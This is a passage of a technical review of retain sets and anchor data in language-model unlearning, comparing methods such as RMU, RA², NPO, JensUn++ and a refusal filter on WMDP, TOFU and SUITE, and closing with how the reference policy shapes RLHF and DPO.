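and it is smallest at Δ = t/(1 + αs²). With α = 1,200 and s = 0.01, as might be the case for a distant anchor, the hazardous activations get 89% of the way to their target. With s = 0.1, they get only 8% of the way. A weight that costs almost nothing with general text can therefore block forgetting with same-field text, much as anchoring both near inputs did in the three-weight model. Lowering α to 1 would let the activations get 99% of the way at s = 0.1, but the activations on retain text would then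 move about 13 times as far.

The swap thus shows that same-field text failed at a weight carried over from WikiText, but it might do better at a lower one. The calculation also doesn't explain the results at layers 6 and 10. Perhaps training at those layers produced a change that separated hazardous papers from harmless ones but also affected answers to general questions, which the same-field anchor did not protect.

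### Adding to the retain set

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, did adjust the weight, and they settled on a mixture of general and same-field text. They mainly aim to make unlearning harder to reverse by training a fresh or deliberately damaged copy of the model to imitate the unlearned one, so they first needed a well-unlearned model. They had trouble producing one from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with the original WMDP texts and public data such as WikiText, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU.

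Lee and colleagues' diagnosis is almost the opposite of Dang and colleagues'. They suspected that the forget and retain texts differ in many ways unrelated to hazard, and that the model can learn to separate the sets by these differences. The loss would then fall without much change in the model's answers to the multiple-choice questions, which resemble neither set. To remove these differences, they had a language model write questions and answers from each collection of texts, so that hazardous and harmless examples had the same format. After trying several combinations, they used the hazardous questions as the forget set and an equal mix of same-field questions and WikiText as the retain set.

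Dang and colleagues report only the accuracies from the swap experiment, but the training losses could help decide between the two explanations. If the texts were too similar, the forget term should have stayed high. If training relied on superficial differences between them, the term should have fallen while accuracy on the hazardous questions stayed the same.

In the RMU runs that Lee and colleagues selected, the retain term had a weight between 0.1 and 0.5 and the forget term had the rest, so α, as defined above, was between about 0.11 and 1, compared with 1,200 in the swap experiment. The model, the layers and the length of the random target also differed, so the lower weight may not fully explain why same-field text was usable here. Lee and colleagues give no scores for the mixtures they rejected, and they measured retained ability only on MMLU as a whole. Their choice is some evidence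 for the mixture because they tried the alternatives, but we can't determine from it what each half contributes or whether the same-field half preserves ability in subjects like virology.

A retain set can also lack examples of a skill. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. After RMU, one such model with 14 billion parameters did badly on WMDP, as intended, but also lost accuracy on hard mathematics and science questions. With negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the forget examples as rejected responses in preference training, its accuracy on these questions fell to zero. Neither Wikipedia articles nor biology papers contain this kind of step-by-step reasoning, so an anchor made of either does not directly protect the skill.

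Wang and colleagues' method, R²MU, adds reasoning traces to what the model must retain. They took the idea from the training of reasoning models, where models learn to imitate such traces. The method also pushes the activations on hazardous reasoning towards random vectors, because the reasoning can reveal what the final answer does not. After ordinary RMU on an 8-billion-parameter model, 19.7% of the reasoning traces on WMDP questions still contained relevant knowledge or pointed towards the correct answer, according to a language-model judge.

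### Damage that an ordinary MMLU score misses

Most MMLU questions have little to do with hazardous biology, so they are an easy test for a model anchored on general text. Ling and colleagues made the test harder by putting hazardous material into the prompt while keeping the question and its correct answer harmless. They did this in three ways:

- **A changed answer option.** One wrong answer becomes a term from the forgotten field. In their example, the question asks what a keloid is, the correct answer is still "a firm mass of scar tissue", and one of the other options is now "SARS-CoV-2".
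- **A hazardous question first.** A WMDP question with its answer precedes the MMLU question, which may be about something as remote as abstract algebra.
- **A label.** A line above the question gives the context as "biosecurity risk", even if the question is about accounting.

The table shows Zephyr-7B's percentage accuracy, averaged over ten runs of each unlearning method. RMU-LAT combines RMU with adversarial training, which is meant to make the forgetting harder to undo. RA² is Ling and colleagues' own method.

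| Model | MMLU | Changed option | Hazardous question first | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| RMU | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |

RMU lowered the model's score by 1.6 points on ordinary MMLU, 8.5 points with a changed option and 26.4 points after a hazardous question. The single run described in the first section was therefore typical. RMU-LAT did better than RMU on ordinary MMLU but worse on all three harder tests, so a developer who compared them only on ordinary MMLU would have chosen the method that did more damage elsewhere.

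KUDA, which restricts its updates with a relaxed form of the projection described in the previous section, did even worse in a separate comparison. It scored 55.3% on MMLU, but no better than guessing when an option was changed (22.9%) or when the question came after a hazardous one (22.7%).

A developer can sometimes notice the damage without any special test. On Qwen3-8B, a newer model, RMU lowered ordinary MMLU accuracy from 72.9% to 57.3%. Accuracy after a hazardous question fell even more, from 73.0% to 44.5%.

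The RMU loss may explain why context has this effect. In Dang and colleagues' analysis, a well-unlearned model moves every token of a hazardous passage, including the ordinary words, to roughly the same random vector. The model can therefore reduce the loss by treating everything that follows a hazardous term as hazardous. WikiText does little to prevent this because it rarely contains hazardous and ordinary material side by side. This explanation fits the gibberish that the RMU model wrote when a biosecurity preface came before the plant-pigment question.

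Same-field text might help with single terms, since harmless biology papers mention many viruses. It seems less likely to help with an algebra question that follows a question on biological weapons, because neither kind of retain set resembles that combination. Ling and colleagues used only WikiText in these experiments, so they did not test same-field text.

### Retain activations as a destination

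RA² (Retain-Anchored Attraction) keeps WikiText as the retain set and also uses it to choose where to send hazardous activations. RMU sends them to a random point unrelated to anything the model normally computes, while RA² sends them towards activations the model produces on ordinary text, which the later layers can still process.

On Zephyr-7B, the method first collects about 5,000 activation vectors from WikiText tokens at layer 7, choosing them to be as far apart as possible. It updates these stored vectors as training proceeds. For each token of a hazardous passage, it finds the three stored vectors closest in direction and trains the model to turn the token's activations towards them. At layer 8, it matches the activations on WikiText to those of the frozen model, as RMU does. The loss is

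$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{\text{attr}}\sum_j w_j\left(1-\cos(h_f,r_j)\right)+\lambda_{\text{ret}}\left\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\right\|^2$$

where h_f is the activation vector of the hazardous token, r_j are the three nearest stored vectors, and the weights w_j are larger for closer ones. In the second term, x is a WikiText passage. The choice of retain set therefore affects both what the model preserves and what it does with hazardous text.

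Ling and colleagues tested how much the destination matters by reversing the sign of the first term, so that hazardous activations moved away from the stored vectors. Compared with the normal version, the biology score barely changed (29.3% to 29.5%) and MMLU rose slightly (56.6% to 57.1%), but accuracy after a hazardous question fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. Both runs used the same retain text, so the difference must come from where the hazardous activations went.

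The weight of the retain term also matters, and ordinary MMLU again shows little of the effect. When Ling and colleagues reduced λ_ret from 260 to 80, MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, but accuracy after a hazardous question fell from 43.0% to 29.3%.

RA²'s advantage over RMU may be smaller than it looks, because RA² usually forgets a little less. Accuracy on the hazardous questions, averaged over biology and computer security, was 29.5% for RA² and 27.6% for RMU. When Ling and colleagues raised the strength of the forgetting term by a third in one series of runs, this average fell from 30.6% to 28.1%. Accuracy after a hazardous question fell from 44.6% to 32.6%, not far above RMU's 29.5%. The two measures are only loosely related, since the run with 43.0% accuracy after a hazardous question had a hazardous average of 28.3%. But small differences in forgetting can evidently accompany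 large differences in accuracy after a hazardous question, so comparisons between methods need closely matched forgetting.

Unlearning methods can also limit the damage without a destination in retain text. In another of Ling and colleagues' comparisons, NPO scored 45.3% after a hazardous question and 54.2% on MMLU, with a hazardous average of 29.9%. Adding RA²'s two retain components raised the first two scores to 49.1% and 57.3% with about the same forgetting, so the components seem useful with other unlearning methods.

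The improvement extends to written answers. On BLUR, a benchmark that combines forget and retain questions in one prompt, Ling and colleagues measured how much of the original model's answer to the retain question each method preserved. RA² kept 70.0% of the original model's score and RMU kept 54.4%. The forgetting also persisted when a harmless question came before a hazardous one, where RA² scored 29.6% on biology.

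### How much retain text is enough

Ling and colleagues also varied the amount of WikiText, cutting the sample in steps from 500 passages to 25. They repeated the remaining passages so that the model saw the same number of examples each time.

| WikiText passages | MMLU | Changed option | Hazardous question first | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 41.8 | 56.3 |
| 250 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 48.4 |
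| 100 | 55.9 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| 50 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| 25 | 56.0 | 58.1 | 51.8 | 48.4 |

On MMLU, 25 passages did about as well as 500, and the worst result came from 250. One likely reason is that every token has its own activation vector, so even 25 passages give the model thousands of vectors to match. The retain term also needs only the frozen model's activations, not correct answers.

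Accuracy after a hazardous question was ten points higher with 25 retain passages than with 500. Weaker forgetting may explain the difference, but Ling and colleagues don't give the WMDP scores needed to check this. In the series that varied the strength of forgetting, RA² scored 53.9% on the same test at a setting where the model still answered 59.5% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. The experiment supports using a small retain set to preserve MMLU accuracy, but it can't show that a small set gives the same balance between forgetting and retention.

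All of these runs unlearned everything at once. A developer who keeps finding new material to remove has to unlearn repeatedly, and small losses can add up. Ling and colleagues split the biology forget set into four parts and unlearned them one after another. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 54.6% after the first part to 27.4% after the fourth, while MMLU fell from 57.4% to 53.3%. After the third part, the biology score was 29.7% and MMLU was 54.3%. RA² reached about the same biology score in a single pass, with MMLU at 56.6%.

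They did not repeat this experiment with less retain text. A small sample could plausibly do more harm over several rounds, because each round would fail to protect whatever the sample omits. If the developer also uses the latest model as the new frozen copy each round, the retain term will preserve the damage from earlier rounds instead of correcting it.

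## Retain sets for facts and people: topic, wording and sentence form

Hazardous biology has no clear boundary, so it is hard to say whether a harmless text resembles it in subject, in vocabulary or only in style. Facts about people are easier to sort, so a developer can write questions that share the forget set's subject but not its wording, or the reverse, and measure which ones unlearning damages and which ones make the best anchor.

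### Three kinds of neighbour

Entity unlearning removes what a model knows about particular people or things, usually in the form of question-and-answer pairs. Suppose the forget set includes "When was J. K. Rowling born?" Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, compared three neighbour sets for questions like this:

- **Same profession.** These questions concern other writers, such as the river on which Mark Twain worked as a steamboat pilot.
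- **Linked people.** These concern people connected with Rowling, such as Emma Watson and her first lead role. Two people count as linked if their Wikipedia pages link to each other.
- **Same sentence form.** These have the same structure but concern unrelated people, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

To measure sentence form, Chang and Lee had GPT-4o replace names, dates and titles with a placeholder. They then counted the single-character edits needed to turn one masked question into another, divided that count by the length of the longer question, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity score. Questions with the same form scored at least 0.75 against the forget set, and questions in the other two sets scored at most 0.4. This separates form from topic but not from the kind of fact requested, since nearly every question shaped like the one about Rowling asks for a birth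 date.

They unlearned ten public figures from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and, in a second experiment, two of TOFU's invented authors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

### The forgetting methods

Besides gradient ascent, Chang and Lee used three forgetting methods. One trains the model to reply "I don't know". DPO treats such replies as preferred and the correct answers as rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected half of DPO, with the loss

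$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\text{forget}}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where π is the model in training, π₀ the frozen original, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If r is the ratio π/π₀ for an answer, the gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, an answer that has become ten times less likely gets only 18% of the initial push. Gradient ascent has no such brake.

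NPO uses the frozen model only on the forget set, so the comparison slows the forgetting but does not directly protect anything else. For that, the developer has to add an anchor. GradDiff, short for gradient difference, is the simplest combination. It adds cross-entropy on retain answers to gradient ascent:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

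To compare the methods at similar levels of forgetting, Chang and Lee adjusted the learning rate and the number of passes over the data until every method had a forgetting score of about 0.65 to 0.75. They scored the remaining answers by averaging four measures, including word overlap with the correct answer and the probability the model gives it.

### Which neighbours lose most

For the real people, scores under all four methods fell most on questions with the same sentence form. After gradient ascent, scores on these questions fell by 51%, compared with 43% on questions about people in the same profession and 42% on questions about linked people. Earlier researchers had mostly built neighbour sets from professions or links, so their tests would have missed the worst damage.

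Chang and Lee report the same pattern for TOFU, but the scores in their appendix do not show it. After gradient ascent, scores fell 35% on the same-form questions and 42% on the other neighbours. The same-form questions also lost less under two of the other methods, and the two sets tied under NPO. The evidence for the finding therefore comes from the experiment with real people.

Even there, wording may not be the cause. When Chang and Lee reworded the questions, those that had originally shared the forget set's form still lost more after gradient ascent, 56% compared with 49% for the others. If the damage depended only on the prompt's wording, rewording should have removed most of the gap. Perhaps unlearning several birth dates damages the model's recall of birth dates in general, and sentence form is partly a proxy for the kind of fact.

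Their gradient analysis is compatible with either explanation. They ran gradient ascent on a group of questions that shared a form and tracked the size of the weight gradients for other questions. The gradients grew faster for questions of that same form, and the gap widened during training. But the size of a gradient does not show its direction, so this is only indirect evidence of the gradient overlap that predicts damage.

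### Which neighbours protect best

Chang and Lee then used each neighbour set as anchor data, with either cross-entropy on the answers or a KL penalty towards the original model. The table gives the percentage of the original score lost on each kind of test question, calculated from their results and averaged over the four forgetting methods.

| Anchor data | Anchor loss | Same profession | Linked people | Same form |
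|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.4 | 58.3 | 65.8 |
| Same profession | Cross-entropy | 55.1 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Linked people | Cross-entropy | 50.1 | 50.2 | 61.0 |
| Same form | Cross-entropy | 50.2 | 53.7 | 46.8 |
| Same profession | KL | 62.1 | 59.4 | 63.9 |
| Linked people | KL | 62.0 | 59.6 | 67.4 |
| Same form | KL | 53.7 | 53.8 | 58.3 |

The same-form anchor protected same-form questions better than the other two anchors did, by an average of 14.7 points with cross-entropy and 7.35 points with KL. With KL, it was also the best anchor for questions about linked people and about people in the same profession. With cross-entropy, it matched the linked-people anchor on same-profession questions and did somewhat worse than that anchor on questions about linked people.

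The results behind these averages differ widely between methods. With cross-entropy, the same-form anchor scored roughly twice as high as the other anchors on same-form questions after gradient ascent, but it had no advantage after NPO. No anchor came close to preventing the damage, since even the best result in the table is a loss of 46.8%. Two of the KL anchors did worse than no anchor on questions about the same profession. Chang and Lee used different training settings to match the amount of forgetting, which may account for some of the smaller differences.

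They also caution that they tested only entity unlearning on mid-sized models. A forget set of research papers on hazardous biology has no repeated question form to copy, so it is unclear what a same-form anchor for it would contain.

### How the retain set defines what to forget

A developer who wants a model to forget the 1986 Challenger disaster has to decide whether it should still know when the space shuttle Challenger first flew. The forget set can't show whether to keep that fact, because the shuttle's name appears throughout it. Only a retain example about the shuttle can indicate that the model should forget the disaster but still know about the shuttle.

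Peleg, Singh and colleagues built the SUITE dataset around this problem (*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, 2026). It covers the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship, with 25 facts to forget for each topic. Direct questions ask for the fact, and reverse questions give the fact and ask for the topic. Indirect questions, used only for testing, leave out the topic's name and require an extra step of reasoning. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model shows no knowledge of it on any of its questions, in any rewording.

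The retain questions vary in closeness and in what they share with the forget set:

| Retain questions | What they share | Challenger example |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | The entity itself | The year of the shuttle's first flight |
| Tiers 1–15 | The subject, to a decreasing degree | From the Columbia disaster to other accidents and missions |
| Form | Only the sentence form | How long Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres |
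| Words | Only a word | The depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench |
| General knowledge | Nothing | The year of Julius Caesar's assassination |

The training data include half of the questions from tiers 0 to 10, half of the form and word questions, and a third of the general questions. Tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test, so results on them show whether protection extends to subjects outside the anchor.

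For comparison, Peleg and colleagues built a narrower training set modelled on an earlier benchmark. Its forget set had only direct questions and its retain set had only tiers 1 to 5, so "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on it with six methods. Accuracy on tier 0 fell from 44% to zero with four methods, and to 12% and 16% with the other two. One of the models refused to give the year of the shuttle's first flight.

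The model treated with RMU also wrote gibberish in answer to ten questions that had nothing to do with spaceflight but used "Challenger" in other senses, including one about the Dodge car. When the researchers wrote the word with a small c, the model gave ordinary answers, though often wrong ones. Training had evidently tied the forgetting to the capitalized spelling.

### Why the training questions hide the damage

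The earlier benchmark tested retention on reworded versions of the retain questions used in training. Peleg and colleagues show that this can make unlearning appear to improve a model's knowledge of a subject even when its accuracy on new questions falls. After NPO with the narrower training set, accuracy on reworded training questions from tiers 1 to 5 rose from 27.7% to 76.5%, while accuracy on new questions from the same tiers fell from 36.0% to 20.8%.

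The anchor loss explains the contrast, because cross-entropy can improve the model on the anchor data and rewording the questions does not remove this advantage. GradDiff, which also uses a cross-entropy anchor, rose to 44.9% on the training questions and fell to 13.6% on the new ones. RMU, which instead matches the original model's activations, scored 26.1% on the training questions and 37.6% on the new ones, both close to the original model's scores.

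General tests would not have revealed the problem either, because the NPO model scored 85% on general knowledge, compared with 86% before unlearning. A test of retention therefore needs new facts close to the forget set as well as new wordings.

### Training on broader data

Peleg and colleagues then trained the same methods on SUITE's Challenger data. The table shows the percentage of disaster facts that the model still revealed in response to at least one question, and its accuracy on all the retain questions held out for testing. PDU adjusts the balance between forgetting and retention during training. JensUn and JensUn++ train the model to refuse questions about the forgotten topic.

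| Method | Facts revealed, narrow data | Facts revealed, SUITE | Retained, narrow data | Retained, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 36 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

With GradDiff, the broader data nearly doubled retained accuracy, a larger gain than most switches to another method would give on the narrow data. With NPO, the model forgot far more, while retained accuracy stayed about the same. With RMU, the model kept more knowledge of other subjects but still revealed every fact about the disaster.

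These runs differ in learning rate and loss weights as well as data, because Peleg and colleagues chose new values for SUITE. For GradDiff, they used a tenth of the earlier learning rate and gave the retain term twice the weight of the forget term, up from equal weight. With equal weights on SUITE, retained accuracy was 41.4%, so the heavier retain weight explains only a little of the gain. The learning rate may explain more. NPO's retained accuracy held up only because they tripled the weight of its retain term. With a weight of 1, accuracy was 33.1%.

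SUITE also changes the forget set. The narrow data contained no reverse questions, and after NPO with that data, reverse questions still revealed 92% of the facts, compared with none after NPO with SUITE. Much of NPO's improvement therefore probably comes from better forget examples rather than better anchor data.

### What JensUn++ adds

JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to keep the model close to the original. This divergence is calculated by averaging the two distributions, measuring the KL divergence from each one to that average, and taking the mean of the two results. Unlike KL, it doesn't depend on the order of the distributions and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

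The method puts half of each answer's weight on the first token, because a wrong first token can change everything that follows. It also rescales the forget loss during training so that its gradient at the model's output is about as large as the retain loss's. This rescaling matters most at the start of training, when a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy has almost no gradient.

Each training batch pairs forget questions with retain questions of the same format, so format alone doesn't distinguish the two. Each same-form retain question goes with the forget question it was based on. Pairing mostly improved forgetting. Under GradDiff, the model revealed 4% of disaster facts with pairing and 40% without it, while accuracy on retained material was about the same.

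Unlearning all four topics in sequence with JensUn++ reduced the proportion of revealed facts from 95% to 3%, while retained accuracy fell only from 53.2% to 51.6%. Accuracy remained weakest on tier 0, where it fell from 44.0% to 38.7%. With GradDiff, it fell to 17.3%.

### Sentence form or distance inside the model

Chang and Lee's results favour choosing retain examples by sentence form. Xu and colleagues choose them by their distance from the forget set in the model's internal representations. They found that the closest retain examples lost the most after unlearning, and they use this in a technique called adaptive neighbourhood sampling. It ranks all retain examples by distance, treats the closest n as the neighbourhood, and draws the example with rank k in proportion to

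$$w(k)=1+\beta\,\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

With β = 2 and a large neighbourhood, training would draw the closest example almost three times as often as one outside the neighbourhood. The method computes the weights once, before training, from the ranking alone. Computing them once seems safe enough, since the distances changed by an average of only 1.1% in a test on part of the data.

Xu and colleagues added this sampling to a method that uses reinforcement learning to unlearn facts about real people. Retention on neighbouring questions rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting barely changed. But they compared it only with uniform sampling, so a retain set chosen by sentence form might have done as well.

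SUITE includes every kind of neighbour, and Peleg and colleagues measured what each contributes by leaving it out. On the Challenger topic, JensUn++ retained 50.5% with the full set, 50.0% without general knowledge, 49.5% without the word questions and 48.5% without the form questions. Form mattered most, as Chang and Lee would predict, but the differences are small and come from one model and one topic. Omitting the form questions reduced accuracy most on tiers 1 to 10, from 34.4% to 30.8%. On the form questions themselves, accuracy fell only from 32% to 30%.

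The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because questions with the same form tend to be close together inside the model. Yoon, Hong and colleagues measured this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) after unlearning some of the fictional authors in TOFU. Questions with the same form as the forget questions were much closer to them, in internal representations and gradients, than questions about the same authors in other forms. Sampling by distance would therefore probably select many same-form questions when the forget set is this repetitive. It can also work with text that has no fixed form, so it is more practical for most forget sets.

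### Harmless data that restore the forgotten facts

Yoon and colleagues studied benign relearning, in which further training on harmless data brings back what a model had forgotten. They made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model unlearn ten of TOFU's authors and tested it on questions that ask for an author's full name. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets: other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, or questions that ask for the full names of different authors.

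After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors did not restore any names, even though those questions contain the names. Training on name questions about different authors restored forgotten names within a few steps. The name questions also worked better after the other two unlearning methods tested.

To explain this, they split each answer into the name to be forgotten and the template around it, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning raised the loss on the template more than on the name. The model had largely lost the ability to produce the words that lead to the name, and further training on the same template restored it. Some of the damage to same-form neighbours may therefore be to a shared sentence pattern rather than to the facts.

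The remedy was to reword the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. The loss then rose about equally on templates and names, and same-form training no longer restored the names after 50 unlearning steps. Side effects also shrank, with a combined score on the retained authors rising from 0.16 with the original forget set to 0.31 with the reworded one, and a score on real authors rising from 0.40 to 0.49. Patil and colleagues had found that forget sets with more scattered representations do more damage, so variety of wording and variety of subject may have opposite effects. The reworded set also took fewer steps to forget, which by itself would reduce the damage.

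BLUR attributed relearning to topic after finding that texts closer in subject to the forgotten material restored more of it. Yoon and colleagues point out that the closer texts also came in larger sets, so the model trained on them for more steps. When they equalised the steps and took the best result from each run, most of the advantage disappeared. For forgotten Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as descriptions of the character. This is good evidence that topic is not the main cause, but it does little to show that sentence form is, since filler text hardly has the form of a trivia question. Yoon and colleagues reply that the filler's similarity score was about the same as the other sets', but all three scores were below 0.2.

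The same-form questions that restored the names were about TOFU's retain authors, so an anchor made of such questions could work against the forgetting it accompanies. Such an anchor did not prevent forgetting in Chang and Lee's runs, which all reached similar forgetting scores, but Chang and Lee did not test whether later training would undo the forgetting. Peleg and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on the retain set itself. After unlearning with JensUn++ and this fine-tuning, Llama revealed 11% of the forgotten facts and a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model revealed 23%. With JensUn instead, the Ministral model revealed 45%.

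### Replacing the retain set

*SHRED* avoids having to choose a retain set by taking its anchor from the forget text itself. The original model assigns a probability to every token in that text. Surprising tokens such as names and dates usually get the lowest probabilities, while common phrases and punctuation get the highest. By default, the method aims to forget the half of the tokens with the lowest probabilities. At those positions, the training target is the original model's distribution with the memorised token removed, and at the rest it is the unchanged distribution. A KL penalty trains the model to match these targets.

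This anchor covers many of the template tokens that Yoon and colleagues found ordinary unlearning to suppress. But it contains no other facts, so it can't directly protect knowledge of other people. On TOFU, the average probability of correct answers about the retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74. It rose on questions about real authors and world facts, where the initial fine-tuning on TOFU had lowered it. The combined utility score ended slightly higher than before, so it doesn't reveal the loss on retained authors.

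On a book benchmark, *SHRED* kept more of the knowledge it was meant to retain than any baseline, although its score fell from 0.669 to 0.519. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people, its general ability score fell from 63.5 to 56.5. One baseline with a retain set scored 58.2 there and forgot slightly more, but it lost all its retained knowledge on the book benchmark. The method also has trouble removing knowledge of whole fields, such as those in WMDP, because it can't suppress a concept that never appears in the forget text. Developers also have to tune the proportion of tokens to forget.

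Another option is to leave the model's weights unchanged and put a filter in front of the model, as *CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) does. A smaller network converts each request to forget something into a vector, which the filter stores. When a user asks a question, the filter compares the question's vector with the stored ones. If the closest is similar enough, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the model answers normally. Adding a batch of requests takes about 0.04 seconds, compared with roughly three minutes for gradient ascent.

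On TOFU, after three rounds of forget requests, word overlap with the correct answers about retained authors was 0.961, against 0.973 for the original model and 0.815 after NPO. The model itself has no side effects, but the filter has a problem similar to over-refusal. In a test about common misconceptions, the score on questions written to resemble the forget requests but mean something else fell from 0.69 to 0.61 in the first round.

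Near neighbours therefore still matter as training data for the filter. Bae and colleagues trained it on pairs of questions with the same meaning but different wording, and on pairs with similar wording but different meanings. When they replaced the second kind with random pairs, only 58% of the filter's refusals were correct, down from 90%. The filter still caught nearly every forbidden question, but it also blocked many harmless ones.

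The forbidden knowledge also stays in the model. Anyone who can run the weights without the filter can retrieve it, so the method offers no protection once a developer releases the weights. Bae and colleagues tested reworded questions but did not fully test deliberate attempts to get past the filter.

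## The reference policy in RLHF

Most unlearning methods use a retain set, whereas RLHF usually uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference policy. In the ideal case, the trained model is a reweighted copy of the reference, so the reference largely determines which responses the model can give.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let r(y) be the reward for response y, π_ref(y) the probability that the reference gives that response, and β the weight of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution π that maximises

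$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of the formula for π* and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

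$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training cannot change β log Z, and the remaining term is zero only when π equals π*. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) interpret the reference as a prior belief about good responses, the reward as evidence, and π* as the updated belief. They also show that without the penalty, maximising the reward makes the distribution collapse.

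Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the probability of the good response by e², about 7.39, keeps the other two the same, and then rescales all three so that they sum to 1.

| Reference | Probabilities before training | Probabilities at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 60%, 30% | 45%, 37%, 18% |
| B | 60%, 30%, 10% | 92%, 6%, 2% |
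| C | 0%, 70%, 30% | 0%, 70%, 30% |

The reward and the penalty weight are the same in every row, so only the reference causes the differences. With reference A, the middle response stays twice as likely as the last one because both receive the same reward. Likewise, if the last response contained an error that the reward model could not detect, training would not make that response any more or less common relative to the middle one.

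A real language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so it never produces the exact zero of reference C. But a very rare response is nearly as hard to promote as one with zero probability. Raising a response's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 with a reward advantage of 1 would require lowering β to about 0.11. The model would also have to sample that response during training before any reward could reinforce it.

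### What each choice of reference preserves

A pretrained model can produce a wide range of text, but it seldom behaves like an assistant. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" by correctly naming George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. With such a model as the reference, a short answer that stops at the right point starts with a low probability, which the reward has to raise.

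The reference policy is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which has already learned from examples to answer the question and stop. It has also picked up the examples' faults and narrower range. In the Olmo 3 line where supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of variety, a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model would not have helped restore it.

Another option is to replace the reference periodically with a recent checkpoint. If training reaches its optimum in each round and the result becomes the next reference, the distribution after k rounds is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(k·r(y)/β), the same as after one round with β divided by k. In the example with reference A, the good response goes from 10% to 45%, then to 86% and 98%. A moving reference limits how far the model moves in each round, but keeps it less and less close to the original model. If an early round introduces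 a flaw that the reward model doesn't penalize, the penalties in later rounds help to preserve it.

### Where the penalty applies

The penalty covers only the training prompts and the model's own responses to them, so a small KL value shows only that the model resembles the reference on those prompts and responses. The model's behavior on other prompts depends on how parameter updates from the training prompts affect it, as with inputs outside a retain set. InstructGPT, for example, needed replay as well as the penalty to limit its drop in performance on public tests.

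Averaging can hide large changes even among the training prompts. If the model has moved 10 nats from the reference on 1% of them and not at all on the rest, the average is only 0.1. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.)

Sampling from the model narrows the coverage further, because training compares the next-token probabilities only after text that the model has written. If a model gradually stops asking clarifying questions, its samples eventually contain none, and the penalty no longer measures how well it would continue after asking one. This direction of KL also penalizes the loss of the habit itself only lightly, as the example of the two story openings showed.

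### The reference inside DPO

DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, starts from the same optimum. It assumes that people prefer response y_w to response y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. Replacing each reward with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z makes Z cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt. The loss for one pair is then

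$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where Δ_θ is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the model in training, and Δ_ref is the same difference under the reference. The reference therefore acts as a fixed handicap for each pair. DPO never samples from the model to measure a KL divergence. The pairs in the dataset are its only anchor data, and closeness to the reference elsewhere is a property of the ideal solution that training does not check.

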